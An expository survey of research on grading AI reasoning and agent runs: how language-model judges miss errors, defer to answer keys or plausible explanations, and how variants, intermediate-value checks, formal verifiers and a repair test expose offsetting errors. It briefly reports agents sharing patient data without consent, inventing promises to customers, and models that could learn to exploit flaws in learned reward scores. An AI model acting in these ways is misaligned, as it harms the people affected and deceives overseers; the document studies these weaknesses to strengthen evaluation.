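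Their comparison with failed runs supports this. Visible signs of an error, such as an error message, appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But in 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one such sign while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with twelve for failed attempts. If recovery were mostly luck, successful agents would not respond to the signs so much more often. An evaluator who fails every run that contains an error would penalise a skill that agents need on unfamiliar systems, where some trial and error is unavoidable. Fan and colleagues use their neutral label so that reasonable exploration does not count as a mistake.

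A similar objection applies to comparing routes. The 15 "different but valid" runs count as lucky passes only because they resemble too few of the earlier solutions. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug, confirmed it, fixed it and tested the fix, as a careful programmer would, but the run scored 37. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of comparing runs with a limited set of known routes. An expert who recognises a bug at once and fixes it in one edit could also score badly.

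Some rule violations may not matter. Sharma and colleagues ask whether an agent that skips the calculator for an easy sum is disobedient or efficient, and suggest that developers state which instructions are mandatory. Cao and colleagues concede that their six checks treat all violations as equally serious, and propose weighting them by risk.

These are good reasons not to fail a run for an untidy message, an abandoned search or an unusual patch. They are much weaker when the agent breaks a rule that protects someone other than its developer. In the patient cases, the most common type of permission violation was sharing a patient's information without consent. An agent that sends medical details to the wrong clinic can ask the clinic to delete them, but deletion doesn't undo the disclosure once staff have read them.

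## Whether graders who read the steps find the errors

Many of the rates for agents rely on a language model judge that reads each run and reports violations. Cao and colleagues checked some of the runs their judge had flagged, but not those it had passed. To learn how many errors a judge misses, researchers need work whose errors they already know. They can ask experts to label mistakes models have made, or plant mistakes in correct work.

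### What a step checker receives and returns

A step checker usually receives the problem, a solution with numbered steps, and a definition of an error. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models check their 237 physics solutions this way. Each model returned a verdict on whether the solution contained an error, the number of the first wrong step, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a one-sentence reason.

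Even people find it much harder to locate the first error than to judge whether a solution contains one. Before the main study, six annotators labelled 18 solutions. On average, two annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step contained the first one. Agreement on the step rises to 64% if neighbouring steps count as a match.

A checker can often tell that a solution contains an error without knowing where it is. If a solver gives 160 as the answer to 17 × 6 + 48, anyone who knows the answer is 150 can see that something is wrong. They still have to read the working to learn whether the error is in the multiplication or the addition.

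This is harder when a solution contains several errors. In an example from the annotators' instructions, a solver misreads a height of R as 2R in step 2, uses 2R from then on, and makes a separate mistake in step 7 that determines the answer. The first error is in step 2, but a checker who works backwards from the wrong answer may well choose step 7.

Language models have the same difficulty. Taşaltı and colleagues cite an experiment by Mittal and Arike in which models were much better at noticing that a chain of reasoning was wrong than at finding the error. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that checking reasoning usually takes more ability than checking an answer, because the checker has to verify many steps and the links between them. A model that can't tell whether an answer is right may therefore be a poor judge of the reasoning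 too.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of how to oversee AI test whether a judge reaches the right verdict, and seldom whether it identifies the true flaw. Identifying the flaw is the harder task. Their datasets include expert notes on the errors but focus on errors serious enough to make the conclusion wrong. A checker could do well on those and still miss errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

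### Checkers that know the right answer

Benchmarks come with an answer key, so researchers often give the checker the reference answer. To test the effect of this, Yeadon and colleagues had each of the eight models check the solutions once without the answer and once with it. When they included the answer, they told the model that it was known to be correct and warned that a solution can reach it despite an earlier false step.

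These are the approximate averages for the eight models, partly calculated from the published results:

| Solutions | Number | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, error in the working | 24 | 52% | 44% |
| Right answer, no error | 130 | 35% | 24% |

Giving the models the reference answer raised recall, the share of flawed solutions they flagged, by 29.9 percentage points when the final answer was wrong. When the final answer was right but the solution contained an error, recall fell by 8.3 points (95% interval for the change, −19.6 to +3.0). The study gives no evidence that the reference answer helped the models catch these hidden errors, but with only 24 such solutions, it doesn't establish that it hurt either.

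The overall score, balanced accuracy, does not show this difference. It is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a checker flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes, so random guessing scores 50%. The models' average rose from 63.7% to 79.6% when they were given the answer. But a program that only compares the final answer with the key would score 88.8%, because it would flag 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and none of the sound ones, even though it would miss all 24 hidden errors.

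Among the solutions with right answers, the models' balanced accuracy averaged 58.6% without the reference answer and 59.7% with it, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Individual models differed widely. Without the reference answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of all flawed solutions and passed 96% of the sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but passed only 8% of the sound ones.

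The models named the exact first wrong step in 26% of the flawed solutions when they were not given the answer and in 38% when they were. They also flagged a step after the true first error more often with the answer (35% of flawed solutions, up from 21%). Working backwards from the conclusion could explain these late flags, but the experiment does not show that the models did this.

Yeadon and colleagues also showed the models one step at a time, with the later steps hidden. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, to 61.4%, and the models located fewer errors, even though this format might seem to force a checker to examine each step. One problem is that every step adds another chance of a false alarm. A checker that wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, independently of each other, would flag 26% of sound ten-step solutions.

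### Swapping the reference answer

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from those with right answers in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a second experiment with seven of the models. They kept each solution unchanged and replaced only the reference answer.

In the first version, they took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told the models checking them that each solution's answer was known to be correct. The models flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when given no answer. In 177 cases, a model had found the first wrong step when given no answer. The model passed the solution in 98 of those cases when told the wrong answer was correct, compared with two when given the true answer.

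The second version used 50 sound solutions but gave the checker a wrong reference answer. The flagging rate rose by 58.0 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the checker marked a step in the working as wrong, rather than the conclusion, though the study's labels show no error there.

Stronger models were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when it was given no answer, but only 19% when the answer it was given as correct matched the solution's wrong one.

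A checker can reasonably trust an answer that it has been told is correct, because a solution that reaches the right answer is more likely to be sound than one that does not. A high score from a checker that has the answer key therefore doesn't show how well it reads the working. Outside an experiment, a faulty key could also make a checker lenient towards a model that gives the same wrong answer. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely had a wrong or physically defective reference answer.

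A plausible explanation can have a similar effect when graders have no answer key. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports on 14 models that judged answers to questions involving images. On average, the models rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade were no more effective than plain ones. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected wrong answers more often when the answers came with an explanation.

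### A score that depends on the judge

CoT-Pass@k is a version of Pass@k meant to exclude lucky guesses. An attempt counts only if its answer is right and a language model approves its reasoning. The model checks each solution three times, and the majority verdict is used. The prompt instructs the model to look for errors in the reasoning even if the final answer is correct.

Taşaltı and colleagues tested whether the judge does this. They started with 720 solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, all written by two small Qwen3.5 models and all with the right answer. A program then made four edited copies of each, and three judges read every version. One was R1-distill, which the metric's developers used, and the other two were larger.

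| Version of the solution | V4-Flash approved | Qwen3.6 approved | R1-distill approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed to a wrong one | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer written throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no detectable effect on any judge, but changing only the final answer had a large effect on the two bigger ones. The solutions in the last row contain more false statements than those in the row above, yet the two bigger judges approved them more often. Their verdicts depended heavily on whether the working agreed with the answer. R1-distill did not favor consistent solutions, but it approved most wrong answers of either kind.

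The second row is weaker evidence than it looks because the program changed one number and left the later steps unchanged, so the solution continues from the original value. This resembles a silently repaired error, and a lenient reader might treat it as a typing mistake. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number mattered to the steps after it. The judges might notice errors more often when a solver carries them forward.

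Other evidence suggests that graders who read the steps would still miss many errors. Taşaltı and colleagues cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which leading models rated as flawless up to half of the solutions that had right answers but invalid reasoning.

CoT-Pass@k checks the final answer separately from the reasoning, so wrong answers never get credit. The judge can lower the score only by rejecting the reasoning behind correct answers, which it rarely does for newer models. Qwen3.6, as the judge, approved the reasoning for 61.6% of correct answers from an older generation of models and 94.8% of those from a newer one.

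The metric further reduces the judge's influence by giving a model credit for a problem if the judge approves just one of its right answers. If the judge has an independent 38% chance of rejecting each right answer, a model with ten right answers to a problem loses credit less than once in 10,000 times. The newer models typically had dozens of right answers to each problem they solved. With 64 attempts, CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 percentage points below Pass@k for the older models but only 4.1 points below for the newer ones.

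The small gap alone does not show that the judge is poor, because even a perfect judge would reject few of the newer models' solutions if those models reason more soundly. The planted errors do make the score hard to trust, because they show that the judge can approve faulty working almost as readily as sound working. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes such a metric publish how its judge responds to planted errors.

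### Missing steps and shortcuts

A solution can fail to establish its answer even if it contains no false statements. Judges often miss this too, sometimes because they supply the missing part themselves. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example in which a model concludes that a system is controlled because it is operational and has dispensers. The model never cites the rule needed to connect these facts to the conclusion. A formal logic program rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it.

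Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required calculation from solutions to school mathematics problems. Four judges passed between 78% and 99% of the shortened solutions. However, the judges were prompted to decide whether the answer followed, and a reader can often work out the missing step. The judges were also small, with 2 to 26 billion parameters. These rates show that judges mostly ignore omitted steps, but not that they accept invalid reasoning equally often.

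Shortcuts are harder to classify. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies solutions that reach the right answer by guessing, searching or recalling a formula where the problem calls for a derivation. Every written step may be true, and in that case a checker that looks for the first false step won't flag the solution. Whether a method counts as a shortcut depends on the problem. Trying possible roots of an equation is legitimate if the solver covers all the cases, but not if the solver stops at the first root that fits while others remain possible.

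The label is debatable in one of Ren and colleagues' examples. A model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested numbers near 200,162 for primality, and multiplied groups of primes until a product matched. They count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves that the answer is right. The solution may be weak evidence of the model's skill in number theory, but its argument is sound.

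Ren and colleagues used a panel of three language models to detect shortcuts and did not let any model judge its own solutions. They compared the panel's verdicts with those of specialists in mathematics, physics and chemistry on about 300 solutions. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It found 61.2% of the shortcuts the experts had identified, ranging from 44% in chemistry to 76% in mathematics. It also flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean.

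According to this panel, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the right answers from eleven models involved a shortcut. Ren and colleagues call these rates lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly reported in a sample where 35% of the solutions involved one. But with the same error rates, the panel would report too many shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30%. If the true share were 10%, it would flag about 21% of solutions. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so its false-alarm rate must vary, and it is unclear whether the reported rate for any particular model is too high or too low.

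Ren and colleagues also told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. With the strictest instructions, the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were right without a shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost score therefore came from answers that the panel considered shortcuts.

### Judges of agent runs

When an agent follows a written procedure, a step checker can compare each action with that procedure. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk where an agent must check the customer, the order, the refund policy and the customer's eligibility before it pays a refund. A fixed script completed every case correctly. A program then changed the run at one point, for instance by skipping the eligibility check, and replayed it. This produced 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones.

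For 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply to the customer was the same as in the clean version. A judge that read only the customer's request and this reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault. It received the same text for the clean versions and flagged them equally often, so the faults did not cause its flags. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the clean versions from the flag rate on the faulty ones, which here gives zero.

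When shown the whole run and told to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. The instruction contributed to this result. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it to judge the reply, the difference between the flagging rates for faulty and clean runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points.

Even the step checker was poor at verifying what the agent told the customer. In another 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented promise or claim to its reply. In one, it said it had cancelled a subscription, although nothing in the run mentioned one. The checker flagged only nine of the 50, and eight of those nine contained the same sentence about a voucher.

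This matters for the customer-service rates, because many of the violations that Cao and colleagues counted were false statements to customers. If GPT-5, their judge, had a similar weakness, the true rates would be higher than reported. But GPT-5 is a much stronger model than the 14-billion-parameter one that Mohammadi tested, and its instructions specifically covered such statements, so it probably missed fewer of them.

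Planted faults can also be easier to find than an agent's own. Mohammadi let a language model handle 60 cases in place of the script, and a set of fixed rules found faults in 13 of them. The step checker flagged only six of those 13. In the other seven, the model stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. In the planted version of this fault, the agent also stopped early but sent a holding message, and the checker caught nearly all of those runs.

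### Criteria written for each problem

A judge told only to look for errors must decide what a sound solution must contain. Mang and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, with criteria worth ten points in total. They then trained their small mathematics model using rubric scores as the reward, rather than rewarding right answers alone.

Their model rubric for Gemini is for a proof that four given points form a square. The solver earns one point for stating which properties they will prove, six for calculating and verifying those properties, and three for drawing the conclusion from them. A solver who shows only that the four sides are equal cannot get full marks, because every rhombus has four equal sides. The criteria must allow any valid method, so a proof that uses diagonals can score as well as one that uses sides and angles.

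Gemini scored a large set of solutions against such rubrics, and Mang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to reproduce the scores. This smaller model then scored the mathematics model's attempts during training. An attempt with the right answer but a missing argument now received a lower score than a complete one, and an attempt with a wrong answer could still receive partial credit for sound steps.

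Mang and colleagues use Verified Pass@1024 for the share of problems a model solves with sound working in at least one of 1,024 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the model scored 62.6% after rubric training, compared with 26.7% after training on right answers alone. The share of problems with at least one right answer, whether or not the working was sound, also rose from about 58% to 84%. Unexplained jumps to a correct expression fell by 71%, from 175 to 50.

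In this experiment, Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples and verified the final results. Mang and colleagues also discarded training problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the answer key. A model trained on Gemini's scores might do well in Gemini's verification by learning to produce what Gemini rates highly, without reasoning more soundly.

Human checks make it less likely that this explains the whole gain. People judged 859 solutions, and Gemini's verdicts matched theirs on 88%. Gemini missed nine of the 304 flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 93 of the 555 sound ones. Mang and colleagues describe the wrong flags as very few, although they affected 17% of the sound solutions. But the rate was almost the same for both versions of the model (17% and 16%), so Gemini's grading did not clearly favor the version trained on rubrics.

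Gemini's missed errors might even have favored the model that had learned from right answers. Eight of the nine came from that model, and one wrongly approved attempt is enough for a problem to count as solved. The sample is too small to correct the scores for this.

The 71% figure is less secure. The count leaves out solutions to which Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so it excludes any jump that grading with the rubric missed. Mang and colleagues also did not test Gemini as a grader without a rubric, so part of the improvement could come from having a strong model as a teacher rather than from the criteria.

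Of the solutions that the smaller scoring model gave ten points, 17.6% were flawed, compared with 98.2% of those it gave zero. A model trained on such scores for long enough may learn to exploit the errors in them.

To reduce this risk, *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses step scores only to choose training examples. The method discards right answers with low scores for the working, then trains the model on the remaining attempts with the usual reward for right answers. In a test on solutions from a seven-billion-parameter model, Claude judged 26% of the right answers to have flawed working, and the method removed 66% of those.

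However, the filter did this by discarding half of all the right answers, and discarding half at random would have removed about 50% of the flawed ones. Among the right answers that remained, the flawed share fell from 26% to about 18%. This is a useful improvement, but the model still learns from many flawed solutions.

### Would a step checker notice errors that cancel?

None of these experiments planted two errors that cancel, so they give only indirect evidence about how well checkers would find such a pair.

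In some ways a pair of offsetting errors should be easier to find than a shortcut or a missing step. In the sum from the first section, the solver writes 17 × 6 = 112 and 112 + 48 = 150. Both lines are false, and a checker that recalculates either one will find an error. If a checker has a 52% chance of noticing each error, independently of the other, it will notice at least one of them 77% of the time.

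The two chances may not be independent, though. If both errors come from one misunderstanding, such as numbering the months from zero, a checker that shares it will miss both. A checker that relies on the final answer will have no sign of either error, because the second error makes the answer match the key.

The closest evidence from real solutions comes from seven physics solutions with numerical or algebraic errors that left the answer unchanged, since at least one of them contains a cancelling pair. The eight models flagged these solutions 57% of the time without the reference answer and 55% of the time with it. They also flagged 35% and 24% of the sound solutions, respectively, so they might have flagged some of the seven without finding an error, and seven solutions are too few to support further conclusions.

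The step checker for the support-desk agent flagged all 50 refunds of the wrong amount, so it might also flag a $220 refund on a $200 ticket, even if a wrong fee later made the balance correct. A judge that read only a reply confirming the $170 increase could not detect the wrong refund.

Rubric training may not reduce such pairs much. The unexplained jumps became rarer, but the number of solutions with errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer, more detailed working, which gives a model more chances to make small mistakes. They do not report how many of the 118 involved cancellations and how many involved absorbed errors.

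Researchers could test checkers directly by slightly changing the method that Taşaltı and colleagues used. They would need four versions of each solution. For the sum, these would be the correct working, one with only the wrong product (ending in 160), one with only the missed carry (140), and one with both errors (150). A checker that reads the steps should flag the version with both errors at least as often as the versions with one. A checker that flags it less often is probably relying on the answer.

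A checker that reports only the first error, as in the physics study, would not show that the errors cancel, even if it succeeded. It would return only the line with 112. To identify the offsetting pair, it would also have to report the missed carry, and someone would then have to run the repair test.

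## Changing the task, checking intermediate values and repairing one error at a time

Graders who read the steps often miss errors, especially when the final answer is right. An evaluator can depend less on a reader by changing the task so that the errors stop cancelling, comparing intermediate values with known ones, or correcting one error and recomputing.

### Changing the numbers

The easiest design is to give the solver the same task with different numbers and grade only the answer. Take the solver who works out 17 × 6 + 48 by writing 112 for the product and then dropping a carry. If the evaluator replaces 48 with 49, the solver adds 112 and 49, drops the carry again, and gets 151, which is correct. If the evaluator replaces 48 with 41, there is no carry to drop, so the solver answers 153 instead of 143.

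A variant exposes a pair of errors only if it breaks the condition under which they cancel. Here the errors cancel when the units column produces a carry, which requires a last digit of 8 or 9. If the evaluator writes three new tasks and picks each last digit at random, there is only a 0.8% chance that all three end in 8 or 9 and leave the errors hidden.

Some pairs of offsetting errors cancel out in every variant of a task. The program that stores March as 2 and reads 2 as March returns every date correctly, so testing it on a thousand random dates would reveal neither error.

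A wrong answer to a variant also helps identify the cause. The answer 153 is ten too high, while the solver's answer to 23 × 4 + 48, where only the carry goes wrong, is ten too low. If two variants each remove one error and shift the answer by equal amounts in opposite directions, that is good evidence that the errors cancelled in the original. Designing such variants, like designing the diagnostic items for pupils, requires guessing which errors to look for.

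*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how often a variant fails to separate right from wrong procedures. It changed the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making the plus sign mean multiplication, and models had to work out the new rule from examples. About 20% of the questions had the same answer under ordinary arithmetic, as with 2 + 2 and 2 × 2, so a model could ignore the new rule and still get them right. The share was 0% when the new rule reversed the sign of every result, and 65% when it rotated the digits of each number, which leaves one-digit numbers unchanged.

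Without examples, no model scored much above 20%. After the researchers removed the questions that ordinary arithmetic answers correctly, no model scored above 0.4%, so almost the whole score had come from applying the wrong rule to questions where it happened to give the right answer. This example doesn't involve cancellation, but it shows that an evaluator should work out what answer the suspected wrong procedure gives on each variant before using that variant.

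O'Brien and colleagues still kept these questions in the benchmark, partly because models might otherwise learn that the ordinary answer is never right. That is reasonable for a benchmark of rule learning, but such questions don't help in a search for hidden errors.

### What a lower score can mean

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) applied the idea to problems from American mathematics competitions. One original problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, and the new versions replace each 1 with another number. The researchers wrote up to five versions of each problem. Their strict score counts a problem only if the model solves every version, while their loose score is the average over the versions.

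On one set of problems, AMC23, the strict scores of six small models were on average 47.9% lower than their original scores, while their loose scores were about 15% lower. Roughly two thirds of the decline in strict scores therefore came from requiring models to get every version right. One of them, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, scored 73.9 on the original problems, 72.0 on the loose measure and 57.0 on the strict one.

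Strict scoring helps detect offsetting errors because a model fails the problem if its errors stop cancelling on even one version. But occasional slips also lower the score. A model that solves each of five versions 95% of the time, independently of the others, solves all five only 77% of the time.

Yao and colleagues attribute the declines partly to contamination, meaning that the original problems had appeared in the models' training data. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), which includes variations of 100 of its 522 university-level problems, draws a similar conclusion from its own results. Recalled answers are hard to distinguish from cancelling errors by score alone, because in either case a model can get the original problem right and the variant wrong.

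A variant may also be harder than the original. According to *MathRobust-LV* (2025), some versions of the problems in GSM-Symbolic, a varied set of grade-school problems, add one or two reasoning steps.

Chance is another explanation. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports the share of previously solved problems that each model missed in a varied form. The median over 18 models was 70% for "kernel" variants, which alter the mathematics of a problem, and 40% for surface variants. Median accuracy fell by only 10.3 percentage points on the kernel variants and 2.1 points on the strongest kind of surface variant. The 70% and 40% figures leave out problems that a model missed at first but solved in the varied form. A model that solves each problem in half of its attempts would miss half of the problems it had solved if it tried the same ones again.

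An evaluator should therefore run the original problem as often as the variants and check which wrong answers appear. If the same two slips caused the failures, the solver's wrong answer to the version with 41 should be 153.

O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, turn another model's explanation into a short program, then ran the program on all the examples that the other model had seen. They wanted to give credit for unexpected rules that fit the examples, but an evaluator could use the same method to test whether a stated procedure works for other numbers, without asking the solver again. In a manual check of 100 translations, 96 faithfully followed the explanation. However, many explanations stated no clear rule, and a solver who drops a carry rarely writes that down.

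### Comparing intermediate values

An evaluator who knows that 17 × 6 is 102 can identify an error in a solution that gives 112 without testing a variant of the task. The solution contains an error whether or not its final answer is correct.

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is an engineering benchmark based on this idea. Each of its 150 templates is a program that chooses realistic numbers for a problem, such as the volume of a chemical reactor, and calculates the intermediate values and the answer. A checker looks for these values in a model's solution and accepts a match within 0.5%. A language model then judges the 11–24% of values that the checker could not match.

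A separate check redoes each displayed calculation from the numbers printed in it, without needing a reference solution. In the sum, it would flag both lines.

This arithmetic check flagged between 0.6% and 23.2% of correct answers across eleven models. A domain expert examined 189 flags and confirmed that 171 were real slips. These answers were correct despite arithmetic errors, but the study does not count how many involved errors that cancelled out. Many of the slips may have been too small to matter, since the grader accepts a final answer within 0.2% of the correct one, and sometimes allows a larger difference if the answer is rounded.

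The rates also depend on how much arithmetic a model displays, because the checker can flag only calculations that are written out. The checker could read about ten calculations per solution from the model with the highest rate and about three from the model with the lowest.

Some errors leave every number right. Gull and colleagues took 60 sound solutions and misstated a rule in each without changing a digit. In one, the original solution calculates the hydraulic radius of a channel, which is its cross-sectional area A divided by its wetted perimeter P:

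R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864

The altered version is:

R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864

The automatic numerical checks flagged none of the 60 altered solutions. Four model judges did somewhat better, but the best, Grok 4.6, caught only 22.

The researchers changed only the formula in the altered line, and the numbers still came from the right one, so the false formula is an unused error. The line also looks like a pair of offsetting errors, as if the solver had inverted the formula and then swapped the two numbers. In that case, correcting only one of the errors would give 7.5 / 6.48, or about 1.16. If a model had written the same line itself, a reader could not tell from the text which explanation was true.

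Missing values are harder to interpret than wrong ones. In another example, the task is to find the vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at a point in a flow. The reference solution calculates two derivatives at the point, −1.3 and 2.6, and subtracts the first from the second to get 3.9. A model instead simplified the expression to 3x and substituted x = 1.3. Its method was valid and its answer correct, but it got credit for only one of the three reference values.

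The model judge can mark such values as unnecessary, but it often fails to. When experts reviewed values that the judge had called missing, they decided in about a third of their readings that the solution's method did not need the value. A measure in *Putnam-AXIOM* that compares a model's reasoning with a reference solution has the same problem. Counting only values that contradict the reference is a safer way to find errors than penalising every absent value.

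Intermediate checks also miss a pair of offsetting errors if both fall between two checked values. For example, a solver who writes only "17 × 6 + 48 = 150" doesn't state the product, so it can't be checked. Gull and colleagues' checker also matches numbers regardless of what they stand for, so a correct number in the wrong role counts as a match.

### Oracles that do not share the mistake

If an evaluator's reference values contain the same mistake as the solver's work, the evaluator will mark that mistake as correct. Gull and colleagues therefore had three experts in each of five engineering branches solve one problem from every template by hand before they saw the program's solution.

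The researchers also planted 20 defects among the templates. In one, an electrical constant was ten times too large. In another, a formula for water flow used the power 3/4 instead of 2/3. The programs carried these mistakes through the calculation, the printed steps and the answer, so the printed lines agreed with each other and recalculating them would reveal nothing wrong. The experts, who could read the code and compare the result with their own, rejected every planted defect in their branch.

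Language models were a weaker safeguard. Three of them reviewed the templates before the experts did, and 147 of the 150 passed after revisions. A majority of the experts then rejected 15 of those 147.

For programs, a second implementation can supply the expected outputs, as the human patch does in PatchDiff. But if two faults in the tested program cancel on an input, both implementations give the same output, so the comparison helps only on inputs where the faults don't cancel. A second implementation therefore works best with varied inputs.

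Data from outside the system can separate faults that always occur together inside it. If the program that numbers the months from zero loads a file in which another program stored March as 3, it interprets the 3 as April. Similarly, the Linux kernel's array exposed the wrong index formula in Claude's operating system.

Neither method works if the expected output is based on the same misunderstanding, as when two programmers misread an ambiguous description in the same way.

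### Machine-checked proofs

A formal verifier is a program that checks whether a statement follows from others by fixed rules of logic. It has no access to the answer the evaluator expects, so a correct conclusion cannot cause it to accept an invalid step.

*LogicGraph* compares such a verifier with model judges. A language model first translates each step of a solution into logical formulas. The verifier, Prover9, then checks whether the step follows from the statements it cites, and whether the conclusion follows from all the premises that the solution uses. The table shows how often each method agreed with human experts:

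| Method | Single steps | Whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Three model judges with a reference solution | 77–87% | 71–84% |
| Prover9 with either of two translating models | 98–99% | 95% |

Checking single steps matters most for offsetting errors. Suppose a solver is told that the alarm is on, that the door locks when the alarm is on, and that the room is safe when the door is locked. The solver misreads both rules, concluding first that the door is unlocked and then that the room is safe because the door is unlocked.

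The conclusion is right because the two misreadings offset each other. If the solver corrects only one, they have a locked door and a rule about unlocked doors, or the reverse, and can't conclude anything about the room. A check of the whole argument passes because the three premises imply that the room is safe, but a check of each step catches both misreadings.

All this depends on an accurate translation. If the translating model silently corrects a misreading, Prover9 approves an argument that the solver never made. The high agreement with experts suggests that this was rare in *LogicGraph*, but its problems are unusually easy to translate. *LogicGraph* generated them from logical formulas and gave the translating model examples of how the wording and the formulas correspond. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta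 and colleagues, 2025) says that it is challenging to translate ordinary mathematical text into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

A valid formal proof can also prove the wrong theorem. Suppose the task is to count the even numbers from 1 to 10, but the formal version uses the range from 0 to 9, as ranges of ten numbers do in many programming languages. The verifier correctly certifies that this range contains five even numbers (0, 2, 4, 6 and 8). The range from 1 to 10 also contains five, so the answer to the original question is still right.

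The two mistakes in the range offset each other. Correcting only the start gives the range from 1 to 9, which has four even numbers, and correcting only the end gives the range from 0 to 10, which has six. The verifier cannot detect the mistakes, because the proof is sound and they are in the statement. Changing the task to count multiples of 3 would expose them, since there are three from 1 to 10 but four from 0 to 9. Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question, or test it on other cases.

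### The repair test with four runs

The designs so far can show that something is wrong. To establish that two errors offset each other, an evaluator has to repair them separately. For two suspected errors, A and B, the procedure is:

1. Describe each error as an action that the solver can repeat on other numbers, such as "drops the carry", and not as a value, such as "writes 150".
2. Prepare a correction for each error that leaves the other alone.
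3. Find the later steps that depend on each error.
4. Recompute those steps four times: with neither error repaired, with only A repaired, with only B repaired, and with both repaired.
5. Compare the four outputs with the correct one.

In the sum, where A is the wrong product and B the dropped carry, the outputs are 150, 140, 160 and 150, which is the pattern in the first row:

| Neither repaired | Only A repaired | Only B repaired | Both repaired | What it means |
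|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | A and B offset each other |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right | A hides B but is harmless by itself |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Neither error changes the output by itself |
| Right | Either | Either | Wrong | There is another error, or a correction is faulty |

The simulated airline customers who left too early fit the second row, and unused and absorbed errors fit the third.

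With more than two errors, the evaluator can repair each one alone and then all of them together. For four errors, this takes six runs, including one with no repairs. These runs are enough to show that every error affects the result, but not which errors offset each other. For example, errors of +10, −10, +5 and −5 cancel in two separate pairs, and the evaluator has to repair combinations to discover this. Trying every combination of four errors takes 16 runs.

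The third step of the procedure can use a method from Mukherjee and colleagues, in which a language model links each step of a solution to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. On two sets of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% of these links, though 19–30% of the links it reported were wrong. In the repair test, a false link causes only an unnecessary recalculation, but a missed link can leave an old value in place and spoil the result.

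These links alone don't reveal a cancellation. Mukherjee and colleagues use the term "accumulation error" for a valid step that relies on a wrong one. If the solver of the sum then divided 150 by 3, the method would label the result, 50, an accumulation error because it relies on the faulty addition, even though 50 is correct.

### When the model writes the remaining steps again

A person or a program can redo a sum and drop the same carry again. But if an evaluator corrects one error in a long piece of reasoning and lets the model write the rest, the model may not repeat the other error. If the evaluator corrects the product to 102 and the model then adds correctly, the answer is 150, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the errors did not cancel.

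Models that reason at length often recover from mistakes in their own text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine models could solve. They cut off each model's reasoning at five points, inserted text such as a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and had the model continue eight times.

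In most cases, more than half of the continuations still reached the right answer. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even with up to five wrong steps inserted, separated by some of the model's own reasoning. Models often expressed doubt right after an insertion. One replied to a false fact with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and then continued correctly.

In a repair test, such a model might notice the remaining error and fix it, and a stronger model is more likely to do so. The smallest model recovered on 65% of the problems when it continued its own altered reasoning, while QwQ-32B recovered on 97% when it took over the same reasoning. An evaluator who uses a strong model to finish a weak model's solution would therefore miss many cancellations.

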